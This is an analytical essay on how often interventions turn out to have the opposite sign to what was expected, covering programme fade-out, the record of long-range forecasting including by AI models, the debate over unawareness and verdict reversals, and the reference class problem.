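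Hart and colleagues' 2025 analysis suggests that such recoveries are unusual. Across the 29 programmes, adult effects were about the same size as the faded effects one or two years after the programme ended. Hart and colleagues propose that a programme slightly changes many skills and circumstances at once, and that these continue to reinforce each other weakly after the original gain has gone.

The size of the initial gain is a poor predictor of how large that remainder will be. Programmes with initial effects 1 SD larger had adult effects only 0.13 SD larger on average, a difference that was not statistically significant and fell to 0.04 SD when Perry Preschool was excluded. A large early gain is therefore weak protection against lasting harm.

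### When a fading benefit meets a lasting cost

Suppose a programme gives children a gain of 0.20 SD that halves every year. It also has a constant cost of 0.02 SD, perhaps because the children missed something else that they never make up. After *t* years, the net effect is

0.20 × 2⁻ᵗ − 0.02.

| Years after the programme | Remaining benefit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | +0.180 |
| 1 | 0.100 | +0.080 |
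| 2 | 0.050 | +0.030 |
| 3 | 0.025 | +0.005 |
| 5 | 0.006 | −0.014 |
| 10 | 0.000 | −0.020 |

The net effect reaches zero when 2ᵗ = 10, after about 3.3 years. In general, if the benefit starts at *B* and halves every *h* years, and the cost is *C*, the net effect reaches zero after *h* × log₂(*B*/*C*) years. Because of the logarithm, even a very large benefit does not delay this point for long. Doubling the initial gain to 0.40 SD adds only one year.

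Whether this counts as a sign error depends on the standard. If the coder judges the children's position at age ten or twenty, the programme counts as an error once the net effect is negative. If the coder adds up the effect over time, as one might for health or income, the early gains count too, and the total stays positive for about 14.4 years.

The crossing also depends on the cost outlasting the benefit. If both halve every year, the net effect shrinks but never changes sign. If the cost halves every two years, the crossing comes after 6.6 years instead of 3.3, and the loss then fades too. If part of the benefit is permanent and larger than the permanent cost, there is no crossing. The average adult effect of 0.04 SD in Hart and colleagues' 2025 analysis already includes any lasting costs, so for the average programme in that sample the lasting benefits were larger. A few programmes could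 still have negative long-run effects.

The model also does not explain every reversal. In the Tennessee pre-kindergarten trial, the children who had been offered places fell further behind the control group between third and sixth grade, which a small constant harm cannot fully explain.

### Telling a lasting cost from harmless fading

If control children catch up, the gap approaches zero. If the programme also does lasting harm of 0.02 SD, the gap approaches −0.02 SD. The two curves look almost the same for the first few years, so an evaluator needs to know why the gap is closing and whether the programme did participants lasting harm.

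*On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out* (Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on why gaps close. It analyses 677 effects from 42 studies of school programmes for pupils at risk of falling behind. Measurement problems explained only a small part of the fading. The pupils kept learning rather than forgetting what they had learned, but they learned more slowly than the control group.

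Dietrichson and colleagues consider two explanations for fadeout most plausible. The pupils may be unable to build on what they learned, for example because their next teacher starts again from the beginning. That wastes the benefit but does no harm. Or the programme may lead parents and schools to do less for these children afterwards, which could do lasting harm. A pupil whose reading has improved may no longer qualify for extra help, and may need it again a year later. If the school gives that help to another child, a coder who counts only the programme's participants will miss that child's gain.

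Some evidence favours the harmless explanation. Watts, Botvin and colleagues studied trials of a preschool mathematics curriculum and found that effects faded faster at sites where pupils learned more in the following year. One would expect this if good teaching helped the control children catch up, though it does not rule out a small harm as well.

In principle, an evaluator can work out where the gap will settle without waiting for decades. If the benefit shrinks by the same proportion each year, three equally spaced measurements *a*, *b* and *c* are enough, because the final level is

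(*ac* − *b*²) / (*a* + *c* − 2*b*).

For the programme above, the first three measurements are 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03, and the formula correctly gives −0.02. But if chance error raised the last measurement from 0.03 to 0.04, the formula would give +0.013. An error of 0.01 standard deviations, far smaller than most trials can detect, would change the predicted sign.

Waiting for the gap to settle does not make the estimate precise enough. A trial would need about 78,400 individually randomised people to have an 80% chance of detecting a harm of 0.02 SD. The programmes in Hart and colleagues' 2025 analysis had an average of 916 participants when they ended. If the true effect were −0.02 SD, a trial of that size would give a positive estimate about 38% of the time.

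It is therefore more practical to look directly for the ways a programme might harm pupils. Researchers can record how many lessons pupils missed to attend, how much extra help they received in later years, how much time their parents spent reading with them, and whether they acquired a label or a disciplinary record that followed them to the next school. If a programme caused each child to lose an hour of school support a week, the loss could show up clearly in school records in a trial of a few hundred children, even if nobody could detect its effect on test scores.

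## Whether weak long-range forecasts make sign a coin flip

No trial has followed its participants for a century, so anyone who judges an act's effects that far ahead relies on a forecast. Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and nobody has shown any skill at 50 or 100 years. A forecaster without skill would do no better than chance at picking which of two acts will turn out better. Some people therefore conclude that the sign-error rate over a century is about 50%, however low it is in trials that last a year.

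### The record at long range

Much of the pessimism about long-range forecasting goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* scored experts' forecasts of elections, economic growth and wars. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy had declined toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found a smaller decline in the same scores than that phrase suggests. The forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes one to two years ahead and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years.

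Muehlhauser also looked for older forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead, but learned little from them. Many were too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would exist by 1991. Few came with probabilities or could be compared with a simple baseline. Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but its scoring was odd. It marked a 1975 forecast about deep-space antennas in 1985 as 13 years off because the antennas already existed in 1972. The review therefore found no good evidence for or against long-range skill.

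Enough time has passed to score some of Tetlock's own questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers that 13 forecasters gave in 1988 and 34 gave in 1997. Both sets of forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions.

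The table gives Brier scores, which are the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The "base rate" column shows the score for giving every country the actual frequency of the event, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Question | Range | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
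|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The experts' error on nuclear weapons at 25 years was half that of the base rate. Expertise made no difference on borders, where the forecasters' advantage over the base rate shrank from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25.

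The 25-year scores partly reflect short-range skill, because an event in year three also counts as an event within 25 years. Four of the nine border changes happened in the first five years and a fifth by year ten. The published averages allow a rough correction. The non-experts gave the nine changes an average probability of 41% at 25 years, and gave the five early ones 46% at ten years. They were told never to lower an estimate as the period lengthened, so their 25-year estimates for the four late changes averaged at most about 35%. Borders that never changed got 14%. The non-experts may therefore have had some idea, more than ten years ahead, of which borders would change.

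This is thin evidence. The experts' success rests on the only three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose topics that change slowly, and they admit to "loading the methodological dice" with easy questions in a placid period. On the other hand, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to round every probability to the nearest tenth. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, which suggests much of the disagreement at that range was noise.

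### Forecasting platforms and AI progress

Public forecasting websites have far more questions, though few run for more than five years. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, so the longer-range forecasts scored better.

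The likely reason is that people ask easier questions about the distant future. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav compared forecasts on the same question and found, as expected, that later ones were generally more accurate. niplav also tried to estimate the range at which forecasts become no better than chance. The estimates ran from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the method, so these data are not enough to determine that range.

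The Rethink Priorities analysis did find that events consistently happened less often than forecasters expected, and that the gap widened at longer ranges. This bias would lead people to overestimate how much an intervention will change, which matters more for the size of its effect than for the sign. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) similarly reports that, across about a million resolved questions on four platforms, forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

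AI is one area where forecasters have recently done badly. In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters" with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have resolved. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the progress that AI actually made on four benchmarks. Superforecasters had given 2.3%, and experts 8.6%, to an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across all 38 questions, the typical individual did no better than a rule predicting that nothing changes or that current trends continue.

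More recent forecasts erred in the same way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

These were mistakes about speed, since nearly everyone expected AI to improve. A mistake about speed can still reverse the sign of a plan's effect if the plan depends on timing. A government that spends ten years training people for a job that AI takes over in five would have done better to train them for something else.

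AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. Benchmarks like these score questions that resolve soon, so they do not test skill over decades.

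### From correlation to sign

Weak forecasts do not make sign a coin flip unless they contain no information at all. Suppose someone predicts the effects of many interventions. The predictions and the true effects are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two), both are centred on zero, and their correlation is *r*. The chance that a prediction has the right sign is

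½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

To derive this formula, we measure everything in standard deviations and write the true effect as *r* × prediction + √(1 − *r*²) × error, where the error is unrelated to the prediction. If we plot the prediction on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical axis, the points scatter equally in all directions around the centre, so the chance of landing in any wedge is its angle divided by the full circle. The prediction is zero along the vertical axis, and the true effect is zero along another line through the centre. The signs disagree in two opposite wedges between these lines, each with an angle of arccos(*r*). The chance of a wrong sign is therefore 2 arccos(*r*)/2π = arccos(*r*)/π, and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

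| Correlation *r* | Share of variation captured (*r*²) | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |

The experts in Tetlock's 2005 book captured about 13% of the variation at three to five years. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 and a 62% chance of the right sign. This conversion is rough because their questions had a few fixed answers instead of a continuous scale.

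The formula also averages over strong and weak predictions. With a correlation of 0.3, a prediction two standard deviations above zero has the right sign about 74% of the time, while one barely above zero is right only slightly more than half the time. People tend to act on the interventions they feel most strongly about, so the average may understate how often they get the sign right.

Half of all effects are harmful only if effects are centred on zero. In the earlier example based on school trials, with a mean of 0.06 SD and a spread of 0.10 SD, 73% of programmes helped, so someone with no forecasting skill who picked at random would choose a helpful one 73% of the time. If their forecasts had a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects and they picked from the programmes that looked better than average, the figure would rise to about 81%. As forecasts get worse, the sign-error rate therefore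 moves back towards the base rate for that class of interventions, which need not be 50%.

Even where effects are centred on zero, a 53% chance of getting the sign right can be worth acting on. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options by following a forecast whose correlation with the true difference is *r*. Compared with choosing at random, they gain on average a fraction *r* of what they would gain with perfect foresight. If perfect foresight would save 1,000 more lives than choosing at random, following a forecast with a correlation of 0.1 would save 100 more. Whether to act also depends on the cost of acting and on whether the harms are larger than the benefits.

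### Forecasting an event and forecasting a difference

The forecasting record so far concerns events, such as whether Pakistan would test a bomb. The sign of an intervention depends on how its outcome differs from its comparator's, and someone who forecasts events well can still be bad at forecasting that difference.

The difference an intervention makes is sometimes easier to forecast than the outcome itself. Nobody can forecast the 2070 rainfall in the invented river town from earlier sections, but if a buy-out has emptied the plots on the low ground, nobody will be living there to drown, whatever the weather. The unpredictable part of the future is the same with or without the buy-out, so it cancels when one outcome is subtracted from the other. This only works if the intervention does not itself change the unpredictable part, and people who worry about very long horizons expect that it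 will.

Forecasters can also predict events well without knowing how an intervention affects those events. Suppose a treaty lowers each signatory's chance of building a bomb from 10% to 8%. One forecaster says 8% for countries that sign. Another wrongly thinks the treaty raises the risk and says 12%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0736 and 0.0752, so it would take roughly 1,400 independent questions to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. Tetlock and colleagues had 82 questions on nuclear weapons and borders combined.

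Alexander (2026) asks in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* whether AI forecasters can handle conditional forecasts as well as ordinary ones. A conditional forecast might estimate how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. This is closer to what a decision-maker needs, but it can still mislead. For example, towns that build flood walls may have more floods than towns that don't, because towns at risk of flooding are more likely to build them.

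Randomised trials avoid this problem because they measure differences directly, so forecasts of trial results are the best available test of skill at predicting sign. *Predicting Experimental Results* (Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, 2018) asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard online workers would try under various payments and messages. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts did much worse in a 2021 study led by Katherine Milkman, which tested 54 programmes to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

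Medical researchers seem to have little idea in advance which of the treatments they test will do better. Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012), in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, combined 743 publicly funded trials and found that new treatments did better than established ones only slightly more than half the time. This does not show that doctors' judgement is worthless, because doctors are supposed to run such trials only when they are unsure which treatment is better, and treatments that looked clearly worse never reached a trial.

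Language models do surprisingly well on this kind of task. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, now an old model, predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the results, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which it could not have seen in training. By the formula, a correlation of 0.90 would mean getting the sign right about 85% of the time. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) asked neuroscientists and language models to tell the real summary of a study from a version with altered findings. The neuroscientists were right 63% of the time, and the language models averaged 81%.

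These results show that people and machines can predict the direction of some effects much better than chance. But the survey experiments measured what people answered minutes after reading a text. A model that predicts those answers may be unable to predict whether a preschool will leave its students behind other children at age twelve. Testing that would require collecting forecasts at the start of a trial and comparing them with the long-term results.

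### Wash-out and lock-in

The coin-flip argument also assumes that distant effects are large enough to determine the sign of the total effect. Many effects fade over time, though, and then the unpredictable years contribute little to the total.

Suppose an act's effects in different decades are unrelated to each other, and a prediction has a correlation of 0.5 with the effect in the first decade and none with the effects in later decades. The table gives the chance that the prediction has the right sign for the total effect. In one column the typical size of the effect halves every decade, and in the other it stays the same.

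| Years counted | Effects halve every decade | Effects stay the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 67% |
| 50 | 64% | 57% |
| 100 | 64% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 52% |

If effects halve, the chance of a sign error barely moves after 50 years, even though the forecaster knows nothing about effects beyond the first ten. If effects stay the same size, the chance drifts towards 50%, as in Greaves's random walk. Effects on test scores usually shrink within a year or two, which resembles the halving column. Over centuries, the persistence studies are too imprecise to show which column is more realistic.

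Effects can also end suddenly. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) considers events that cancel whatever difference an earlier act made. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, an effect has a 37% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 years. Cancellation reduces the expected size of an effect but doesn't reverse its sign, because a cancelled effect is zero.

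Lock-in is the opposite case, in which an event fixes some state of affairs so firmly that it lasts. Human extinction is the clearest example, and Greaves and MacAskill rely heavily on it in their case for strong longtermism. Lock-in weakens the coin-flip argument because it stops new disturbances from building up, even though it keeps distant effects large. If an act's effect becomes permanent after the first decade, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.5 still has a 67% chance of getting the sign right after 1,000 years. If lock-in comes after five decades of effects that never shrink, the permanent effect includes forty unpredictable years, and the chance is 57%.

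Because lock-in would make a mistake as permanent as a success, anyone who wants to influence the far future should ask how soon lock-in will come and how well people can predict its direction.

### Whether skill over years carries over to centuries

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that anyone's judgements correlate positively with outcomes at very long range. DiGiovanni disputes the claim that our judgements about total consequences must be at least slightly better than chance. Research on near-term forecasting is only weak evidence for that claim, because nobody has ever checked such judgements against total consequences. They may track something other than the truth. For example, people are more likely to think of possibilities they find interesting, and nobody can correct for considerations nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni holds that there is no principled way to weigh these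 points against each other.

On this view the correlation is unknown rather than zero. If it could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.1, the chance of the right sign could be anywhere from 48% to 53%, and the forecast would give no clear reason to prefer either act. The weak point in this reply is the negative end of the range. For the correlation to be negative, people whose forecasts do somewhat better than chance at 5, 10 and 25 years would have to do worse than chance later on. General unpredictability would not cause that, but a systematic bias towards options that end badly would. Such a bias is possible, since people who promote an intervention have reasons to overlook its distant costs, but someone who relies on it needs evidence that it exists.

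The sceptic has a stronger case in doubting how much the 25-year record proves, because history ran only once and one rare catastrophe would have reversed the ranking of experts and non-experts. In 1997 the nuclear proliferation experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, while the non-experts put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the experts got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

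Short-range accuracy also does not identify whom to trust about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' scores on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

Tetlock's 1997 forecasters also gave probabilities of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, periods that end in 2047 and 2097. The experts' averages were 29% and 40%, and the other forecasters' were 30% and 42%. Because the forecasts are so close, the outcomes will do little to show whether the experts knew more.

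## Estimating how often a newly noticed consideration reverses a verdict

People can discover that a judgement about the far future was mistaken before any outcome is known, for example when someone points out a side effect that everyone had overlooked. This suggests a second way to estimate sign error, which is to count how often further thought has flipped a verdict from good to bad, or from bad to good, without new outcome data.

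Such reversals stem from unawareness. A person may never have thought of some consequence, or may have only a crude idea of it, such as "this could backfire somehow". DiGiovanni calls having only a crude idea coarse awareness.

### Eating less beef

DiGiovanni's best example is the campaign to get people to eat less beef. Many people who care about farmed animals thought it was clearly good until they considered that some people who give up beef eat more chicken. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Small animal replacement problem* (2018), a cow yields about 750 pounds of meat and a chicken about 5, so it takes 150 chickens to replace one cow.

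A campaign that spares one cow therefore raises the number of animals killed if people replace more than 5 of the 750 pounds, or 0.7%, with chicken. Counting days on the farm instead of deaths raises the break-even point to about 9%. This assumes that a chicken lives for six weeks and a beef cow for eighteen months, so 150 chickens live about 6,300 days in total and the cow about 550. Charity Entrepreneurship also thinks that chickens have much worse lives. If a chicken's day is three times as bad as a cow's, the break-even point falls to 3%.

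Anyone who knew the size of the animals and the habits of shoppers could have seen this by putting the two together.

Later evidence made the new verdict less secure. Faunalytics' *Quantifying the small body problem*, a meta-analysis, found no overall evidence that people ate more chicken or fish after programmes that encouraged them to eat fewer animal products, though results varied enormously between studies. This doesn't justify returning to the original confidence, because eating just 9 grams more chicken a week would cancel the gain in animal days from eating 100 grams less beef, and a diet survey would probably miss so small an increase. Only the first change of verdict counts as a flip here, because it came from thought alone, whereas the second came from data.

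### The induction from past flips

DiGiovanni argues that because people who tried hard to do good kept finding considerations that reversed their verdicts, today's verdicts are probably missing some too. Sometimes people found a whole new scale of consequences. A donor might start with global poverty, then notice that farmed animals outnumber humans, that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and that future beings may outnumber them all.

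A discovery can also reverse a verdict just by lowering the estimated benefit. As with fadeout, a known cost may then outweigh the remaining benefit, or another project may turn out to be better.

A long history of flips suggests that more will come, but it does not imply that today's verdicts are probably wrong, because a second flip undoes the first. If flips arrive at random and we expect *n* more on average, the chance that the final verdict differs from today's is (1 − e⁻²ⁿ)/2. That is 9% when *n* is 0.1, 43% when *n* is 1, and almost 50% when *n* is 3. Such a history is therefore a reason to suspend judgement rather than to do the opposite of what seems best.

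In the 1970s the philosophers of science Larry Laudan and Hilary Putnam discussed a similar argument, that today's successful theories are probably false because many successful theories of the past were. *The Grand Pessimistic Induction* lists four standard objections, and each has a counterpart here. The first is that present theories are more successful than past ones, as present charity evaluators may be better than their predecessors. The second is that the argument relies on biased statistics, as does any collection of flips compiled because they were flips. The third is that it lumps together different fields. The fourth is that it ignores the parts of old theories that survived. Similarly, the beef flip changed the advice about which meat to avoid but not the concern for animals.

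### A biased sample of considerations

The more serious worry in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) is that the considerations people have noticed are not a random sample. People who like to act may think mainly of reasons to act, and risk-averse people mainly of dangers. The ideas people come across also depend on whom they talk to and what they happen to read.

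Suppose there are 10 equally weighty considerations in favour of a project and 12 against it, for a true balance of −2. An enthusiast notices 8 of those in favour and 3 of those against, and puts the balance at +5. Of the eleven considerations not yet noticed, nine count against the project. Correcting the estimate would require knowing how much more likely the enthusiast was to notice one kind than the other, which means knowing about the considerations they missed.

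A common reply is that we don't know which way the unnoticed considerations point, so they cancel out in expectation. In a 2026 restatement, DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction is different from having reason to think the two sides balance exactly. For instance, noticing one new danger should change our view of what else we have missed, but nobody knows by how much.

In the *AMA*, RobertJones posted a question on behalf of the AI model Claude, which pressed this point using an urn of biased coins. For every coin that favours one side, the urn holds another that favours the opposite side equally, so a coin drawn at random has a one-half chance of landing on either side, however little we know about it. Claude suggested treating unnoticed considerations the same way until we have a specific reason to think them lopsided. DiGiovanni replied that we can have general reasons to expect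 lopsidedness, such as the biases above, even if we can't name a single missing consideration.

This seems right, but the size of the imbalance matters as much as its existence. If the known considerations add up to +10, the verdict is safe if bias could have hidden at most 2 in either direction, but not if it could have hidden 50. DiGiovanni thinks that for total consequences, almost nothing limits how much bias could have hidden.

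### Surprises or misjudged risks

In the same discussion, in July 2026, Ben West asked for the clearest example of a flip, in which people had a narrow range of estimates on one side of zero, noticed something, and ended with a narrow range on the other side. DiGiovanni offered the beef example but thought this standard was too strict. A change from a wide range centred on a benefit to a wide range centred on a harm is also some evidence that the first verdict was fragile. Clear flips should be rare in judgements about the far future, since hardly anyone claims to be confident about it.

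West replied that the supposed surprises were known risks that people had misjudged. West recalled meeting the beef problem early on, perhaps in a 2007 article by Brian Tomasik. *How much direct suffering is caused by various animal foods*, on Tomasik's website, ranks poultry and eggs well above beef for suffering per kilogram. West said the same of warnings that publicise the dangers they describe, a risk that had a name by 2011. West also said that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, used to talk a lot about undiscovered causes but have mostly stopped, and that their discussions now seemed to be more precise versions of those in 2016.

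DiGiovanni answered that many of these cases still count. People knew vaguely that a campaign might backfire but gave the risk too little weight because they could not see specifically how it would happen.

The number of flips in the record depends partly on this definition. Although a donor harmed by a bad verdict has little reason to care which kind of mistake it was, the remedies differ. Wider error margins can deal with a known risk that people tend to underrate, but they are harder to set for a risk nobody has imagined.

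The quiet decade is also weaker evidence than it seems. If big new considerations arrive at random at a constant rate, ten years without one is compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of up to 0.3 a year, or 30 in a century. If one arrived every thirty years on average, 72% of decades would have none. Another participant, mal_graham, objected that the movement is too young to show much and that one should look at what people thought a thousand years ago. West granted that failing to find past flips doesn't rule out future ones.

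### A bound on the chance of a flip

The following month, West (2026) expressed the dispute as a formula. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* compares a person who has the facts but has not worked out their implications to a computer that has not finished its calculation. Let *v* be the person's current estimate of how much better act A is than act B, and V* the estimate they would reach after unlimited thought. A flip means that *v* and V* have opposite signs.

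Each new consideration changes the estimate. West assumes that a rational person can't predict the direction of these changes, because anyone who expects further thought to lower an estimate should lower it now. The changes are then uncorrelated, so the expected squares of all future changes add up to the variance of V* around *v*. West calls this sum *R*. If two changes remain, with expected squares of 3 and 1, *R* is 4.

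Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, then gives

P(flip) ≤ 1 / (1 + *v*²/*R*).

To prove the formula, suppose *v* is positive and let D = V* − *v* be the total future movement, which has mean zero and variance *R*. After a flip, D is below −*v*, so (*c* − D)² is greater than (*c* + *v*)² for any positive number *c*. The average of (*c* − D)² is *R* + *c*². The chance that a nonnegative quantity exceeds a given level is at most its average divided by that level, so the chance of a flip is at most (*R* + *c*²)/(*c* + *v*)². Choosing *c* = *R*/*v* minimizes this bound and gives the formula.

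| *v* compared with √*R* | Most the chance of a flip can be | Chance if V* follows a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 80% | 31% |
| Equal | 50% | 16% |
| Twice as large | 20% | 2% |
| Three times as large | 10% | 0.1% |

The middle column gives upper limits, and the true chance may be well below them. In the second row, the true chance reaches 50% only if V* is about equally likely to be just under zero or just over 2*v*. For the limit to fall to 5%, *v* must be about 4.4 times √*R*.

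The person must still estimate *R*, and West does this by extrapolating from the moves so far. Suppose three considerations have moved an estimate from 0 by +8, −4 and +2, so that *v* is 6. The squares of these moves are 64, 16 and 4, each a quarter of the one before. If that pattern continues, *R* is 1 + ¼ + … = 1.33, and the chance of a flip is at most 3.6%. But if the next consideration moves the estimate by −5 instead of about 1, the estimate falls to 1. If each later square is again a quarter of the one before, *R* rises to 8.3 and the limit on the chance of a flip rises to 89%.

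West's model for this is chess, in which unlimited calculation would reveal every consequence of a move. A beginner may want to win a pawn with a bishop, then notice a pinned knight that makes the capture a blunder. The chess engine Stockfish searches longer when its choice of best move keeps changing and stops once the choice settles. The commenter Pedro Afonso objected that such rules work because programmers tuned them on huge numbers of games, and that engines can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West replied that the inequality holds for any distribution, but accepted that the estimate of *R* does not.

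West's essay was one of 76 entries in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It was shortlisted but did not win a prize, and the three judges, including DiGiovanni, reported that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*).

### Where the assumptions could fail

Real people's estimates can move in predictable directions. The enthusiast above has an estimate of +5 and eleven considerations still to find. If each seems equally likely to add or subtract 1, *R* is 11 and the formula gives at most a 31% chance of a flip. But nine of the eleven will subtract, so the balance will end at −2 and a flip is certain. The inequality is valid, but the enthusiast applied it with a false assumption of equal odds. Someone who knew about the bias could correct for it in advance, but DiGiovanni argues that we don't know its size or even its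 direction.

Extrapolating *R* also requires people to find large considerations before small ones, and West argues that they roughly do. Someone choosing between two research projects will think first about how useful the results would be, and only much later about which project a friend called Bob finds cooler. Bob may turn out to be an influential politician in five years, but the person had no reason to expect that, so the order was right given what they knew.

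This is plausible for considerations that people can already imagine and rank, but much less plausible for those they can't. The donor who moved from poverty to farmed animals to wild animals found larger numbers at each step, and nobody can tell from the early steps of such a sequence how much is left to find. West acknowledges that the formula would not be reassuring if extremely important new considerations turned up every day.

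There is a further disagreement about *v*. DiGiovanni uses a set of probability functions instead of one, an option Greaves raised for bednets, and counts one act as better than another only if its expected value is higher under every function in the set. On that view, someone's estimates may range from −1 to 3 with no reason to pick one number, so there is no *v* to put into the formula. West hopes to show that ordinary expected-value reasoning suits people once they have bounded their unawareness, but the calculation assumes a single expected value from the start.

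Even if every assumption holds, the formula describes a person's own model rather than the world, as West says. It gives an upper limit on how often thinking harder would change their verdict, given the facts they have. The planners of Bangladesh's tubewells could have thought for years without reversing their verdict if nobody had suspected arsenic. West's impression is that the most convincing reversals came from missing facts like this. If so, reversals from thought alone would be rare, but the sign-error rate would be just as high.

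Some people hope to find the missing considerations by acting. *The Learning Trap*, an essay by the AI model Claude Fable 5 that Dan Pandori entered in the same competition, models an agent who can stay in a familiar field worth 1 per step or enter a new one. The new field either is worth 2 per step or loses the agent 50 on first contact, after which the agent retreats. Entering is better on average if the chance of a good field is above 34% when 100 steps remain, or 9% when 500 remain. DiGiovanni replied that becoming aware of *new* considerations is much easier than becoming aware of all those that determine the sign, and that nobody knows how many steps remain.

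### Data that would test the rate

Nobody has counted reversals in a sample that wasn't chosen for containing them. A coder could start with every recommendation that a charity evaluator published in, say, 2010–2015, and trace each one to the present. For each reversal, the coder would record whether the cause was a consideration nobody had raised, a known one that was given more weight, or a new fact. The coder must also decide whose verdict counts. Tomasik may have raised the beef problem in 2007, but Faunalytics' *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (2026) warns that institutions that look only at carbon can still mistake a switch from beef to chicken for an obvious win.

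Testing West's assumptions requires more detailed records, in which evaluators write down *v* and *R* and then log each later move with its cause. If the moves are unpredictable, they should average about zero. If large considerations come first, the squared moves should shrink over time. The formula itself can be tested by counting flips. Among 50 verdicts with *v* twice √*R*, it allows about 10, and 16 or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

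An experiment could separate the effect of further thought from the effect of new facts. Researchers would give teams the same packet of evidence about a programme, ask for a verdict after an hour and again after a month, and allow no outside reading in between. DiGiovanni suggests comparing fields instead, to see which forecasting methods perform well where people have often discovered crucial considerations.

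Coders in any of these studies should also record how much thought each verdict received. If evaluators stop thinking about a programme the day they approve it, they will never reverse its verdict, however many considerations they missed.

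## Choosing a reference class and combining rates

Anyone who has collected several sign-error rates still has to decide which one applies to a new project. Suppose a foundation is considering a campaign for safety rules on a new technology and hopes the campaign will do good for fifty years. The campaign is a social programme, an untested remedy, a push for regulation and part of a movement, and each of these reference classes has a different sign-error rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

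### Why nobody can simply look up the rate

The standard advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Theory of Probability* (1949), is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. If a man is ill, for example, death rates among men of his age with the same illness give a better estimate of his chance of dying this year than death rates among all men of his age.

This advice fails when two classes overlap. Suppose that 10 of 100 past safety campaigns did harm, that 30 of 100 foreign-funded campaigns did, and that only 5 campaigns belong to both groups. If the new campaign is a foreign-funded safety campaign, those 5 are its narrowest class, but they are too few to give a reliable rate. Neither larger class is narrower than the other, and their rates are consistent with any number of the 5 having done harm. Adding more details eventually leaves the new campaign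 as the only member of its class, with an unknown rate of either 0% or 100%.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that other accounts of probability also face the reference class problem. If probability is the support that evidence gives to a claim, someone must choose which evidence to count. If it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, someone must choose how to describe the set-up. Accounts that allow any consistent degrees of belief avoid the problem, but they provide no guidance on what to believe. Hájek concluded that conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, is more basic than unconditional probability.

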